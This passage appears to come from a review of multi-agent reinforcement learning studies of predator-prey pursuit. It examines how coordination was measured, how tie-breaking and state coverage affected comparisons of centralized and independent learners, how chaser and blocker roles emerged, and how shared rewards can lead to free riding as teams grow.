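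Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, had already used random stand-ins to find out how much each member contributes to a team. They calculate a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages how much the team's reward rises when an agent joins, over the different groups it could join. For two predators with random stand-ins, *A*'s value is

$$\tfrac12\big([c(A,r)-c(r,r)]+[c(A,B)-c(r,B)]\big)$$

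In the first example, the Shapley values are 0.04 for *A* and 0.03 for *B*, which add up to the pair's whole advantage over random play. If the pair made 0.13 captures per step, the values would rise to 0.055 and 0.045. A Shapley value splits any gain from working together between the partners, so one can't tell from it alone whether such a gain exists, but the pair measure isolates that gain.

This measure also doesn't depend on how the predators coordinate. The extra captures would show up even if the predators coordinated only through the prey, as some of Yong and Miikkulainen's did.

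The choice of stand-in affects the result. Heuillet and colleagues compared random moves with two alternatives, standing still and copying the actions of another trained agent. A random partner may lead a trained predator into situations it rarely met in training, where it hunts badly. That would lower the scores with a random partner and make the original pair look more coordinated than it is, so this bias can't explain why the researchers found so little coordination.

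The measure can also be zero when predators cooperate. Two predators might help each other corner a prey but lose as much time by neglecting the other prey as they save. The measure then correctly shows no net benefit, although the predators coordinated in the broad sense of responding to each other.

### Together at the capture but rarely better as a pair

On the 5×5 grid, the trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators in 20 of the 24 combinations, but flanked prey less often in 21. The researchers say that a team coordinates if the pair beats its parts and the predators also catch prey together or flank them more often than random ones do. The pair beat its parts in only 2 combinations, so at most 2 can count as coordinated.

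More joint catches and less flanking are what we would expect if two predators chase the same prey from the same side. They arrive at about the same time, but the second adds little because it isn't blocking an escape route. The rewards may have encouraged this. A predator had to be in the capture cell to earn its 100 points, so an independent learner had no reason to hold back and cut off the prey for its partner. A centrally trained team earned 200 points if both predators landed on the same prey and 100 if only one did.

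The strict rules for judging the measures may have hidden small benefits. A difference had to go the same way in at least eight of ten training runs, pass a significance test and exceed a minimum size, which for the pair measure was 5% of the team's capture rate. The researchers then corrected for testing 24 combinations at once. With ten runs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, which becomes 0.047 when multiplied by 24, just under the threshold of 0.05. A pair that beat its parts in nine of ten runs would have a p-value of at least 0.004, which could pass after the correction only if many other combinations had already passed.

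So the other 22 results don't prove the predators gained nothing. Some pairs may have benefited a little, or in most runs but not all. But catching together met the researchers' criteria in 20 combinations, so the replays were sensitive enough to detect a consistent effect. A large and regular benefit from hunting as a pair should have appeared in more than two combinations.

Predators trained with centralized learning (CQL) coordinated no more than IQL predators, and CQL agents did worse in both roles on both grids. Faster prey didn't lead to general teamwork either. The researchers had predicted that slower predators would coordinate more, because *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* reports that they do.

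The predators did not coordinate at all on the 8×8 grid. The researchers had made no predictions for these measurements and call them exploratory. The predators had also learned much less on this grid, so the result is weaker evidence of what well-trained predators would do.

### Averaging over a partner

CQL predators might fail to coordinate because their shared table contains no useful joint plan, or because they don't carry out the plan it contains. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers hypothesized that the problem was in the table. If one predator is exhausted, the table might assign a low value to pursuit for the whole team, so the fit predator waits as well. For the revision, they tested how the predators turn the table into moves.

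A CQL predator in the main experiment does not look up the best joint action. It averages the value of each of its own moves over the five moves its partner could make, and takes the move with the highest average:

$$a_1=\arg\max_{a_1}\frac15\sum_{a_2}Q(s,a_1,a_2)$$

The partner does the same for its own moves. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, had studied a related rule in which the learner weights each of the partner's actions by its estimate of how likely that action is. CQL treats the partner's five actions as equally likely, even when training has made some of them very unlikely.

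Averaging can discard a good plan. Suppose that each predator can either chase a fast prey or block its escape, and the team's table contains these invented values:

| | Partner chases | Partner blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | 4 | 10 |
| **Predator blocks** | 10 | 0 |

Chasing is worth 7 on average and blocking is worth 5, so each predator chases. The team gets 4, although two other plans in the table are worth 10 each. Each predator picks the action that is safer with an unknown partner, a tendency related to relative overgeneralization.

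Claus and Boutilier found that learners with joint tables often performed little differently from independent ones. An independent learner records only its own action and the resulting reward, so its values also average over what its partner does. A team that stores joint values and then averages them therefore loses most of the extra information in its larger table.

The researchers therefore added a variant called joint-execution CQL, which uses the same table and learning update. Its two predators act on the single best joint action, which in the example would be one of the plans worth 10. The variant showed a benefit only with faster prey and unlimited stamina on the 5×5 grid, where it cut the average capture time by 42%, from 40.8 to 23.7 steps.

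One would expect a joint plan to help against fast prey, since a predator that merely follows will fall behind. The limited-stamina version may have failed because the tables contain no information about stamina, so the team can choose a joint move that one predator is too tired to make. The other predator's half of the move may then help no more than having no plan.

The gain shows that CQL predators in this setting had missed a better way of hunting, so their lack of teamwork was a failure and not just a sensible preference for solo chasing. But the comparison was with the same method using averaging, against prey trained with CQL, so the gain alone does not show that centralized learning beats independent learning. Joint execution also requires the predators to agree on a plan. If each used its own copy of the example table and broke the tie between the two best plans at random, both might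 chase or both might block.

### Joint actions that nobody had tried

Joint execution brought no benefit anywhere on the 8×8 grid. Most of the values in the table weren't based on experience, so the best plan according to those values wasn't useful.

The smaller grid has 23 free cells, so four agents can occupy it in 23⁴, or about 280,000, arrangements. The larger one has 58 free cells and 11.3 million arrangements. Each arrangement has 25 joint actions, so a team's table has about 7 million values on the small grid and 283 million on the large one. Even if all 200,000 episodes had lasted the full 200 steps, the team would have taken only 40 million joint actions, leaving at least 86% of the large table at its starting values.

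The agents visited nearly every arrangement on the small grid many times. On the large grid they reached only about half, and they visited most of those once or twice. In two visits to an arrangement, an independent learner can try up to two of its five actions, but a centralized team can try at most two of its 25 joint actions.

The starting values add to the problem. All values begin at zero, and most steps of a hunt have a negative reward. Suppose two predators are each three steps from the nearest prey, in a state new to the team, and both move one step closer. Each loses 5 points and gets a bonus of 1.2 for the approach, so the team's reward is −7.6. If the next state is also new, a single update with a step size of 0.25 lowers the value of this joint action to −1.9, while the other 24 stay at zero. The next time the team is in this state, the sensible approach has a lower value than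 every joint action the team hasn't tried.

This can be useful during training because it pushes a learner to try every action. But a team would need at least 25 visits to a state to try all its joint actions, and on the large grid it rarely made more than two. The joint action with the highest value in the table was therefore usually one the team had never taken, so the team was in effect choosing at random among untried moves.

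### How a tie-breaking default picked the winner

When several actions share the highest value, a program has to pick one, and descriptions of algorithms rarely include the rule for doing so. The program can choose at random or take the first in the list, as many standard routines do. The choice matters more when ties are common, as they were on the 8×8 grid, where untried actions all had a value of zero. The bonus for approaching prey couldn't break these ties, because it is mathematically equivalent to raising the initial value of every action in a state by the same amount.

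In the final comparison, all methods break ties at random. On the 8×8 grid, giving one method a fixed default instead decided whether IQL or CQL came out ahead. A predator that always takes the first tied action keeps moving in the same direction through unfamiliar territory, for example north until it reaches a wall, while one that chooses at random wanders. If only one of the two methods has the default, the result partly reflects this difference in movement and may have little to do with the size of the table.

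A fixed default can also make predators look coordinated. Suppose the list begins with north and then east. In a state neither predator has seen before, both go north. In a state they have seen once, north has already lost value, so both go east. Across many such states, one predator's move predicts the other's very well, and the measure of move dependence rises, but only because both predators use the same list.

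Such a rule can even help a team, because partners that share it avoid working against each other. A predator loses this benefit when its partner follows a different rule, so a comparison that mixes learning methods can lower a team's score for reasons unrelated to what the team learned.

### Three checks for a fair comparison

To test whether the agents had learned anything, trained agents were compared with random ones against opponents that moved at random. The trained agents did better in every setting and every training run, including on the 8×8 grid, though their advantage there was small. Trained predators caught random prey 1.8 to 2.9 times as fast as random predators did on the 5×5 grid, but only 1.14 to 1.45 times as fast on the 8×8 grid.

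*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* recommends keeping this check against random opponents, reporting how much of the state space the agents covered, and making sure that all methods break ties the same way. A learning check alone would not have revealed that the ranking on the larger grid depended on a default.

These are basic checks, and Tan tested agents against random play in this task in 1993. But the revision points out that a leading evaluation protocol for cooperative multi-agent learning compares methods only with each other, with no random baseline or coverage check. A significance test would not reveal that a difference came from a tie-breaking rule, because such a difference can be consistent from run to run.

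### A task that never required a partner

The study's main limitation is that one predator could always capture prey alone, so the results apply to tasks that permit teamwork without requiring it. The researchers propose repeating the comparison in a task that a lone predator cannot complete. Under Benda's capture rule, a team that never learned to flank would catch nothing, and its low score would make the failure obvious.

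The researchers also acknowledge that they used the same learning settings for every method without tuning them, so CQL might do better with settings tuned for it. They found a flaw in the learning update, too. No reward follows the final capture in an episode, but all their methods add the estimated value of the next state as if the hunt continued. Since the methods share the flaw, it may not favour any of them, though it could affect a table of joint actions differently from a table of individual ones.

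Longer training or different starting values might change the results on the 8×8 grid. For example, if the starting values were well below zero, an untried joint action would no longer look better than one that had worked, and joint execution would use plans the team had tested. It is unclear whether this would restore the gain seen on the smaller grid, because a team that stops trying new joint actions early may never find the good ones.

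## Predators that did learn to hunt together

Predators that learn independently can still divide the work of a hunt, at least when a lone predator can hardly ever catch the prey. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (eLife, 2024), Kazushi Tsutsui and three colleagues trained predators that each learned independently, and some teams split into chasers and blockers. Biologists have often taken divided roles in hunts by lions and chimpanzees as a sign of advanced cognition, and the researchers wanted to know whether trial and error could produce the same pattern.

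### One chase under fifteen conditions

The researchers adapted Lowe and colleagues' continuous pursuit task. One prey and up to three predators moved as discs in a square with no obstacles, 20 disc-widths on each side. The prey had to avoid every predator for 30 seconds, or 300 steps. When a predator caught the prey, the predators gained 1 point and the prey lost 1. Any agent that left the square also lost 1 point.

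The experiment varied the number of predators (one, two or three), their acceleration (120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's), and whether a capture earned the point for every predator (shared reward) or only for the one that touched the prey (individual reward). The two reward schemes are identical for a lone predator, so there were five kinds of team, each tested at three accelerations, making 15 conditions.

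Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every action, replacing the table used in ordinary Q-learning. A predator's network took in the predator's position in the square and the positions and velocities of all the agents relative to the prey. The predator then accelerated in one of 12 directions or did nothing.

Predators that were faster than the prey or equally fast succeeded in almost every episode, regardless of team size or who got the reward. Even a lone predator succeeded 99% of the time at either speed. Extra predators shortened these hunts only a little, so there was little to gain from teamwork, and the researchers limited the rest of their analysis to slow predators.

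A slow predator rarely succeeded alone, and each additional predator raised the success rate and shortened the hunt. The paper shows the slow predators' success rates only in a graph, but it compares them with a prediction for predators that have no effect on each other. If a lone predator succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* such predators should succeed with probability

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

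If a lone predator succeeded in 20% of hunts, for example, two would succeed in 36% and three in 49%.

| Slow predators | Reward | Success compared with the prediction | Match between each predator's map and the prey's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Its own | Used to make the prediction | 0.95 |
| Two | Individual | Not much higher | 0.83 and 0.78 |
| Two | Shared | Much higher | 0.65 and 0.01 |
| Three | Individual | Much higher | 0.41, 0.56 and 0.45 |
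| Three | Shared | Much higher | 0.17, 0.54 and 0.03 |

A team can also beat this prediction through lucky encounters, so the pair with individual rewards is a better baseline. Its predators moved at the same speed as those in the pair with a shared reward, but it did not clearly beat the prediction, so having a second predator can't by itself explain the shared-reward pair's success. The comparison is imperfect because each pair faced a prey that had trained against that pair.

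Tsutsui and colleagues told a reviewer that they counted a hunt as successful if the prey left the square, so the success rate is not purely a rate of captures. The predators earned nothing for this during training, but the researchers argued, reasonably, that a trained prey sometimes leaves because several predators are pressing it.

### How the researchers identified chasers and blockers

The last column of the table gives the correlation between each predator's heat map and the prey's. The heat maps show where each agent spent its time over 1,000 test episodes. A predator that follows the prey everywhere will have a similar map, as the lone predator did. With individual rewards, both predators in a pair behaved this way. With a shared reward, one predator still followed the prey, but the other kept to a few places, and its map was uncorrelated with the prey's. The researchers call the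 first a chaser and the second a blocker.

The researchers also compared how far the predators travelled during a hunt. With individual rewards, teammates covered similar distances. With shared rewards, one predator usually travelled farther than the other, though the distributions overlapped, so the two sometimes swapped roles. This division of roles was clearer in pairs than in trios.

The researchers also compared the predators' actions with what a predator trained alone would have done in the same situation. Chasers chose the same action as the solo predator more often than blockers did. This shows that blocking was a new behavior the predators learned in a team. The researchers did not put two solo-trained predators in the arena together, which would have been a stronger test.

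The maps and distances can't distinguish a blocker from an idle predator, because both travel little and stay in a few places. In the pairs with a shared reward, the chaser also made more of the captures, as it would if its partner were idle. But these pairs did far better than a lone predator, which rarely succeeded, so the partner that travelled less was probably contributing. In the trios with a shared reward, the blocker tended to make more of the captures, which is hard to explain if it was idle.

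Three predators did about as well with individual rewards as with shared ones, which makes the role of the reward less clear. A reviewer asked how predators that shared nothing could be said to cooperate. In their reply, Tsutsui and colleagues accepted the description "a more limited form of cooperation" and compared it to that of groupers and moray eels, which hunt together without dividing the catch. They had found hunts in which individually rewarded predators used the edge of the square and a teammate's chase to cut off the prey. They suggest that the confined space made this easier.

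Coordination that helps the team is collaboration even if each predator hunts for itself. A shared reward therefore seems to have mattered for pairs of predators but was not required in general. Other researchers dispute that sharing rewards helps at all.

### From distances to actions

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers examined the last hidden layer, where 32 numbers summarize the situation before the network assigns values to actions. They plotted these summaries using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together when reducing many dimensions to two, and coloured each point by the two predators' distances from the prey. The colours formed clear regions for pairs with a shared reward but not for pairs with individual rewards.

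This suggests that the predators with a shared reward sorted situations by each predator's distance from the prey. The network did not receive the teammate's distance as an input, so it would have had to compute that distance from the positions.

The researchers then wrote a simple program to test whether distances alone could produce this kind of hunt. Each programmed predator first checks whether it or its teammate is closer to the prey. If the teammate is closer, the program also compares a distance with a threshold of 0.4, a fifth of the square's width. Depending on the results, the first predator chases, takes a shortcut or heads straight for the prey. The second either chases or goes to a waiting point near the top or bottom centre of the square and stays there until the situation changes.

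Against the prey that had trained with the shared-reward pair, the programmed predators succeeded in 74.4% of episodes, taking 12.9 seconds on average. Their maps correlated with the prey's at 0.60 and 0.20, roughly the pattern of the learned pair. So a mapping from distances to actions can produce an effective hunt with divided roles. But the researchers gave the two predators different rules and took the waiting points from the learned predators' behaviour, so the result doesn't explain how the roles arose in the learned pair.

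### What the reviewers disputed

In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that distance-based representations "mediated" the collaboration. One reviewer objected that this causal claim rested on correlations. Testing it, the reviewer said, would require changing the representations inside the network and checking whether the behaviour changed as predicted. The researchers did not run such a test, but revised the paper to describe the hunts as "related to" or "associated with" these representations.

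Another reviewer found the t-SNE plots unconvincing. A third suggested training networks to imitate the programmed predators and plotting those networks in the same way. Tsutsui and colleagues did so and found that the plots again separated to some extent by distance, even for a linear network, which only takes weighted sums of its inputs. The plots may correctly reflect distance-based decisions, since the programmed predators use distances. But a linear network can't do much to reorganize its inputs, so some of the separation may come from the inputs themselves.

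The reviewers also questioned the larger conclusion that predators can hunt together without modelling their partners. The researchers had not built such a model into their agents, but a network could still encode its teammates' likely behaviour in its weights. The researchers agreed that this would be hard to rule out and narrowed their claim to say that the agents had no explicit mechanism comparable to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe or want.

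This concession matters for the debate about animal minds but does little to weaken the evidence of collaboration. If a blocker's network does predict what the chaser will do, the two are coordinating more closely. The lack of a causal test matters more here, because it leaves open how the predators coordinated. The blocker could have been responding to its teammate, or it could have learned where prey tends to flee and reacted only to the prey. Shifting the teammate's apparent position, as Zaroukian and colleagues did with MADDPG predators, would help distinguish these possibilities.

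### Humans in the role of the prey

Tsutsui and colleagues tested their slow predators against ten people who steered the prey with a joystick, to check that the predators had not merely adapted to one prey, as Atif and colleagues' predators apparently had. Each person played 50 episodes against each of the five kinds of team.

The main results held up: larger teams succeeded more often and finished sooner, and the maps again showed predators dividing roles when rewards were shared and taking similar paths when rewards were individual. The predators' internal summaries of these hunts differed clearly from those of the original hunts, which suggests that the human-controlled prey had led them into unfamiliar situations. Their division of roles was therefore not specific to one opponent.

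The test was not especially demanding, though, because the people escaped less often than the trained prey did. A reviewer also pointed out in the public reviews that one good strategy might work against any prey, since the predators could see everything in a simple arena.

The baseline was also flawed, because against humans the lone predator sometimes stopped moving and stayed in a corner. This would lower its success rate, and with it the prediction for independent predators, so part of the teams' advantage over that prediction could come from the lone predator's stopping. The comparison between shared and individual rewards doesn't depend on this baseline.

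### When a low score counts as a lack of cooperation

Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, reached the opposite conclusion about independent learners. They used Simple Tag, a version of Lowe and colleagues' task in which three predators chase one faster prey and the predators all receive the same reward. Some predators learned independently, using deep Q-networks or proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps. Others learned with MADDPG or with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO whose critic uses information from all agents.

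The independent predators earned little reward, and Lee and colleagues concluded that they "did not manage to learn how to cooperate". MADDPG predators earned slightly more than those using deep Q-networks, which the paper attributes to better cooperation. MAPPO predators earned much more, and the paper takes this as a sign that they had learned to trap the prey together.

All these judgements rest on curves of reward during training, and the paper reports no measure of roles, positions or responses to teammates. Good solo hunting can produce a high score, and a low score has several possible explanations. The predators may have failed to learn how to chase, chased well but got in each other's way, or even cooperated against a prey that was unusually good at escaping. The last is a real possibility because each method trained both sides, and the prey with a deep Q-network scored higher than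 any other prey.

Lee and colleagues write that agents in this task learned to perform well individually, which would point to a failure of teamwork specifically, but their paper reports no test of a predator hunting alone. To check this, one could run each trained team against the same fixed prey, then repeat the hunts with one predator at a time. If single predators did well and the team did no better than their separate skills would predict, poor coordination would be the likely cause.

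The proposed cause is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the independent predators not sharing network parameters, meaning that each had a separate network. But by their own description, no agents in this task shared parameters, including the successful MAPPO predators. Tsutsui and colleagues' predators also had separate networks, and they still divided their roles. MAPPO's critic may have made the difference, or its default settings may have suited the task better, since Lee and colleagues did not tune any of the methods.

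### Why being slower helped in one study

The three studies of independent learners differ in how hard it is to hunt alone and in what a predator must do to earn a reward:

| Study | Can one predator catch the prey? | Who gets the reward? | What does each predator see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsutsui and colleagues | Almost always if fast or equal, rarely if slow | All predators or only the catcher | All positions and velocities |
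| Lee and colleagues | Not tested; the prey is faster | All predators | The full state |
| Atif and colleagues | Yes, at every speed | Each predator in the capture cell; central learners add these rewards together | All positions, but not stamina |

The predators had a nearly complete view in all three, so what they could see probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. Speed looks more important. Tsutsui and colleagues' fast predators had almost nothing to gain from teamwork, while the slow ones had a great deal to gain. But making the predators slower on Atif and colleagues' grid did not lead to general teamwork. Neither study isolates the reason, but their designs suggest several possible ones.

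One difference is the size of the speed gap. In the eLife arena, a slow predator had 80% of the prey's acceleration. On the grid, fast prey moved two cells for every one the predators moved. A predator moving at half the prey's speed may not reach an escape route in time to block it, and if captures become rare, the predators have fewer successes to learn from. Teamwork might emerge most readily when the prey is too fast for one predator but not for two. Testing this would require changing the speed in small steps, much like the experiments Asher and colleagues proposed.

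The reward is another possible explanation. With a shared reward, the eLife blocker received a reward wherever it was when its partner touched the prey, but an independent predator on the grid received nothing for blocking for its partner. The eLife pairs with individual rewards fit this explanation, because they were just as slow as the pairs that shared rewards, yet both predators chased. The trios fit it less well, because they did some blocking without sharing rewards.

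The grid predators may also have failed to find or use a plan that would have helped them. Joint execution helped Atif and colleagues' predators in only one setting, where the prey were faster than they were. So being slower had created an opportunity for teamwork there, which the predators missed when they chose actions in the ordinary way.

Finally, the studies counted different things. Suppose a slow chaser drives the prey toward a blocker and is still several cells behind when the blocker catches it. Atif and colleagues would not count this good teamwork as catching together, because the chaser is too far away. Slow predators could therefore score badly on this measure while hunting well as a team. This can't be the whole explanation, because the measure of whether a pair outperforms its individual members counts captures regardless of where the predators are, and it rarely showed a benefit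 either.

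## Shared rewards and free riding in growing predator teams

A shared reward can give a predator a reason to block for its teammate, as it apparently did for the slow pairs in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*. But if moving reduces a predator's reward and every team member gets part of each catch, a predator may do best by resting while the others hunt, which is called free riding.

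Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing rewards undermines coordinated hunting*, argue that sharing rewards is neither necessary nor sufficient for coordinated hunting. They trained predators with MADDPG and claim that those that share rewards free ride, that their hunting stops improving once the group grows past a small size, and that their coordination is not a Nash equilibrium. The last claim means that at least one predator could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

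### A share too small to chase for

A small calculation shows how the incentive works. Suppose each of N predators can chase or rest. Each chaser succeeds with probability 0.3, whatever the others do. A capture pays 10 points, which the whole team splits equally, and each chaser pays a cost of 0.2. If all the other predators chase, one more makes a difference only when it succeeds and the others all fail. It therefore adds

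$$10\times 0.3\times 0.7^{N-1}$$

to the team's expected reward, and gets one Nth of that amount itself.

| Team size | Added to the team's reward | The predator's own share | Best for the team | Best for the predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.47 | 0.49 | Chase | Chase |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.084 | Chase | Rest |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.012 | Rest | Rest |

In a team of six, the last chaser would earn the team 0.50 points and lose 0.2 by chasing, but its own share of the 0.50 would be only 0.084. If it rests, it is free riding. In a team of ten, the last chaser would lose more points than it added, so the team is better off if it rests.

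Predators that each weigh their own share of the reward against what they lose by chasing settle at two chasers in a team of ten, although eight would be best for the team. Of the eight that rest, two are not needed and six are free riding. In teams of four or five, four predators chase and the team succeeds 76% of the time. In a team of six, only three chase and success falls to 66%, and in a team of ten it falls to 51%. The incentive to free ride can therefore by itself make a team stop improving and then get worse as it grows.

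An observer can't tell which kind of idleness a predator is showing without knowing the reward for a capture, the penalty for chasing and how likely the others are to succeed without its help. Biologists face the same problem. *Explaining workers' inactivity in social colonies from first principles* notes that inactivity in a group sometimes serves a function and sometimes fits Mancur Olson's free-rider argument, in which individuals gain by leaving the work for a common good to others.

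*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives a proposition for teams whose members choose how much effort to exert, bear the burden of that effort themselves and split the output equally. In equilibrium, each member's effort falls as the team grows and stays below the level that would be best for everyone.

Free riding in this example depends on the private cost. If the predators also split the costs equally, each would get 1/N of the team's net result, so whatever was best for the team would be best for each of them. If a predator idles under a pure team reward, its idling must therefore have another cause, such as a learning signal too noisy to teach it to contribute.

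### Full rewards and individual rewards

Many MARL tasks don't split the reward. If every predator gets the full 10 points for a capture, the last chaser's own gain equals what it adds to the team, which is 1.47 in a team of three, 0.50 in a team of six and 0.12 in a team of ten. It then chases in the two smaller teams and rests in the largest, which is best for the team.

This assumes that a capture is worth 10 points to the team no matter how many predators are rewarded. Adding up the predators' rewards instead would make a capture by a team of ten worth 100 points. The tenth chaser would then add 1.21 points and no longer look redundant. *s$^3$* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, avoids summing rewards this way because a larger team would score higher merely for being larger.

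With an individual reward, the catcher keeps all 10 points. Suppose that when several chasers succeed, one of them gets the reward at random. In a team of ten where everyone chases, each predator receives an average of 0.97 points, far more than the 0.2-point penalty for chasing. But the tenth chaser adds only 0.12 points to the team's reward on average, so most of what it earns comes from catches its teammates would have made without it.

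Individual rewards therefore prevent free riding but can cause too much chasing. In this example, every member of a team of up to 49 would gain by chasing. A team of 49 would lose 9.8 points to the chase, almost the whole value of the capture, and a count of captures would not reveal this waste.

### Dividing the kill by distance

*Sharing is Not Needed* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2021), the workshop version of the study, describes a modified form of Lowe and colleagues' pursuit task, with two obstacles and one prey. Two of the changes matter for free riding. Predators lost points for moving, in proportion to the force they exerted, and touching the prey no longer earned a reward unless the touch killed it, which happened one time in five.

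The reward for a kill was fixed, and the predators divided it according to their distance from the prey at that moment. The researchers took this rule from observations that proximity to the kill affects how chimpanzees divide meat. Each predator's share was

$$R_i\propto (d_i+1-k)^{-s}$$

where *d* is the predator's distance from the kill, *k* is the smallest possible distance between two agents and *s* is the "selfish index". Suppose one predator is touching the prey and its only teammate is one unit farther away. At an index of 0 they get half each. At an index of 2, the nearer predator gets 80%. The researchers used seven values, from 0 to 10,000, and at the highest the nearest predator gets practically everything.

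The study varied the selfish index along with team size, the cost of moving and the prey's speed. *Imagined We* (Zhao, 2023), a master's thesis that restates the study, reports teams of two to six predators, cost ratios from 0 to 0.03 and prey speed multipliers from 0.65 to 1.3. Each group of predators and prey trained together for 60,000 episodes of 75 steps.

In the tests, the predators chased a prey drawn at random from all the trained prey, so a team could not score well just because its own prey had learned badly.

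The researchers judged coordination by the number of kills per episode. They also measured the total force the predators exerted, but report no measure of roles, positions or responses to teammates. In one illustration, a predator moves to the side, potentially to block the prey, and the researchers interpret this as a sign of sophisticated coordination. They don't report how often this happened or whether it depended on the reward.

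### Predators that stopped moving

The evidence that sharing rewards discouraged effort is strong. Predators that shared rewards equally almost stopped moving at even a small cost, and they earned nothing once the cost ratio reached 0.01. The most selfish predators kept killing at a high rate even at the highest cost ratio, which was three times that level, and their effort depended less on the cost.

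But a team in which nobody hunts is an odd case of free riding, because there is no catch to share. In the worked example, some predators would still chase in a team of ten. All of them would rest only in a team of more than 15, where a lone chaser's share would be worth less than what it loses by chasing.

The predators may have stayed still because each one's share of the reward for a kill was smaller than the penalties for the movement needed to make it. Alternatively, they may have learned to rest before they learned to hunt, since an untrained predator is penalized for every movement and rarely kills anything. Selfish predators faced the same difficulty early in training, but in a team of six, the killer's reward was up to six times as large as under equal sharing.

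The selfish index changes both how much the killer earns and whether the others earn anything. An experiment could separate these effects by giving every predator the full reward for each kill while keeping each predator's individual penalty for moving. If the predators then hunted, their small shares of the reward would be the likely reason they had stayed still; otherwise, there would be another cause. Zhao and colleagues do not describe such an experiment.

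### What a plateau in kills can show

As teams grew, kills by selfish predators rose linearly, while kills by predators that shared rewards equally stayed level or fell. With six predators, kills always increased with the selfish index. Zhao and colleagues report these trends as statistically significant (p < 0.005, p = 0.013 and p < 0.001) and plot the kill counts as coloured surfaces.

Each comparison pools results across the conditions it does not show, so the comparison of team sizes includes runs with movement penalties at which equally rewarded predators never killed anything. Those runs would help flatten the trend even if equally rewarded predators hunted better in larger teams when they could move without a penalty. The plateau appeared in this mix of conditions and may not be a general property of shared rewards.

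The selfish predators' linear rise isn't clear evidence of teamwork either. Six predators hunting independently, each killing prey at the same fixed rate, would make six times as many kills as one.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that the plateau makes shared rewards a poor model of animal hunting, because in many species larger groups hunt more successfully. But MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), whom they cite for this, write in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison* that the success of hunting carnivores usually peaks at two to five hunters and then levels off or declines.

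An observational study of wolves in Yellowstone National Park found that hunting success levelled off at about four wolves for elk and about 11 for bison, though a straight line fitted the bison data nearly as well. A lone wolf captured elk in 14% of attempts and bison in 1%. An earlier study by the same researchers found that wolves in groups of more than four held back when hunting elk.

The worked example suggests that the two prey would differ because an extra hunter stays useful in larger groups when the prey is harder to catch. If each wolf had an independent chance of success at these rates, the tenth wolf would add about a quarter as much as the first against elk, but 91% as much against bison.

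The wolves' restraint can also be read in two ways. MacNulty and colleagues call reduced cooperation in large groups free riding, but they explain the wolves' behaviour by saying that the downsides of hunting had come to outweigh the extra success of the group. If that extra success is measured by its full value to the pack, the wolves that rested were doing what was best for the whole pack.

Some hunts don't fit the example because the hunters' chances are not independent. *Beneficial laggards* describes group hunts in which success depends on how many animals encircle the prey, not necessarily on how hard each one works. Suppose a capture worth 10 points takes four predators in a team of six. If three are already in place, the fourth adds the whole 10 points and gets 1.67 as its share, well above the 0.2 points it loses by hunting. A fifth adds nothing. Joining a lone hunter also adds nothing,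 so a team in which everyone rests can stay that way.

### Testing for an equilibrium by retraining

Zhao and colleagues tested whether shared rewards could sustain good hunting once predators had learned it. They took predators trained for 60,000 episodes with individual rewards and trained them for another 60,000, either with individual rewards again or with equal shares. In the workshop version, kills fell significantly under equal shares, both with a cost ratio of 0.02 and with no cost. The researchers concluded that coordination under shared rewards is not a Nash equilibrium.

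The fall with no movement penalty is the more revealing result, because free riding can't explain it. Without that penalty, a predator gains nothing by resting. Something else about the change of reward must have disrupted the hunt. One possible cause is that each critic had learned to predict individual rewards, so its predictions would have been wrong when the equal shares began.

Retraining also doesn't directly test for a Nash equilibrium, because all the predators changed at once. A direct test changes one agent's behaviour while the others keep theirs. A retrained team can move away from an equilibrium because several agents change together or because the learning method is unstable. A better test would freeze every predator except one, train that one with a shared reward and see whether it earned more by hunting less.

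According to Zhao's thesis, however, hunting together is the "optimal Nash equilibrium", and the predators abandoned it for a worse equilibrium in which nobody moves. This contradicts the paper if both refer to the same conditions. Whether hunting together is an equilibrium can depend on team size. In the worked example, everyone chasing is an equilibrium for three predators but not for six.

The thesis reports a second experiment in which predators had nothing to gain from free riding. Three predators shared rewards equally and moved without penalty, but this time they chased one, two or four prey, all faster than they were. The predators' performance fell as the number of prey rose, even though there were more targets to catch. Zhao attributes this to each predator turning to whichever prey was nearest instead of committing to one target.

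A measurement in the thesis complicates that explanation. The thesis uses entropy to describe how widely the predators spread their touches among the prey, where lower entropy means more focus on the same target. The MADDPG predators had lower entropy than both human players and a model designed to commit to a joint goal, so they were more focused by this measure, yet they performed worse than that model. They may have stuck to one prey but chased it badly, or the measure may not capture commitment within a single chase.

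### Hunters that leave the catch to a teammate

Individual rewards have their own drawback when one predator must hold back so that another can catch the prey. Suppose two predators catch it 30% of the time if both chase and 80% of the time if one blocks, but the blocker never makes the catch itself. If a capture is worth 10 points and we ignore penalties for moving, each predator averages 1.5 points when both chase. With individual rewards, a predator that switches to blocking gets nothing, so both keep chasing. If they split the reward, each averages 4 points when one blocks, so both do better than if they both chased.

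Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, found this kind of hunt among three pursuers chasing one evader. The evader followed a fixed rule for escaping. The reward was 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every other step. With individual rewards, only the pursuer that made the capture received the reward for it. With "mutual" rewards, each pursuer received the sum of all three pursuers' rewards.

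The pursuers learned separately, using DDPG, for 125,000 episodes, while the researchers lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 and kept the evader's at 1.0. Pursuers with individual rewards did well while they were faster than the evader, but their success dropped quickly once they lost that advantage. They did no better than a greedy strategy of running straight at the evader. Pursuers with mutual rewards kept up their performance until they were half as fast as the evader.

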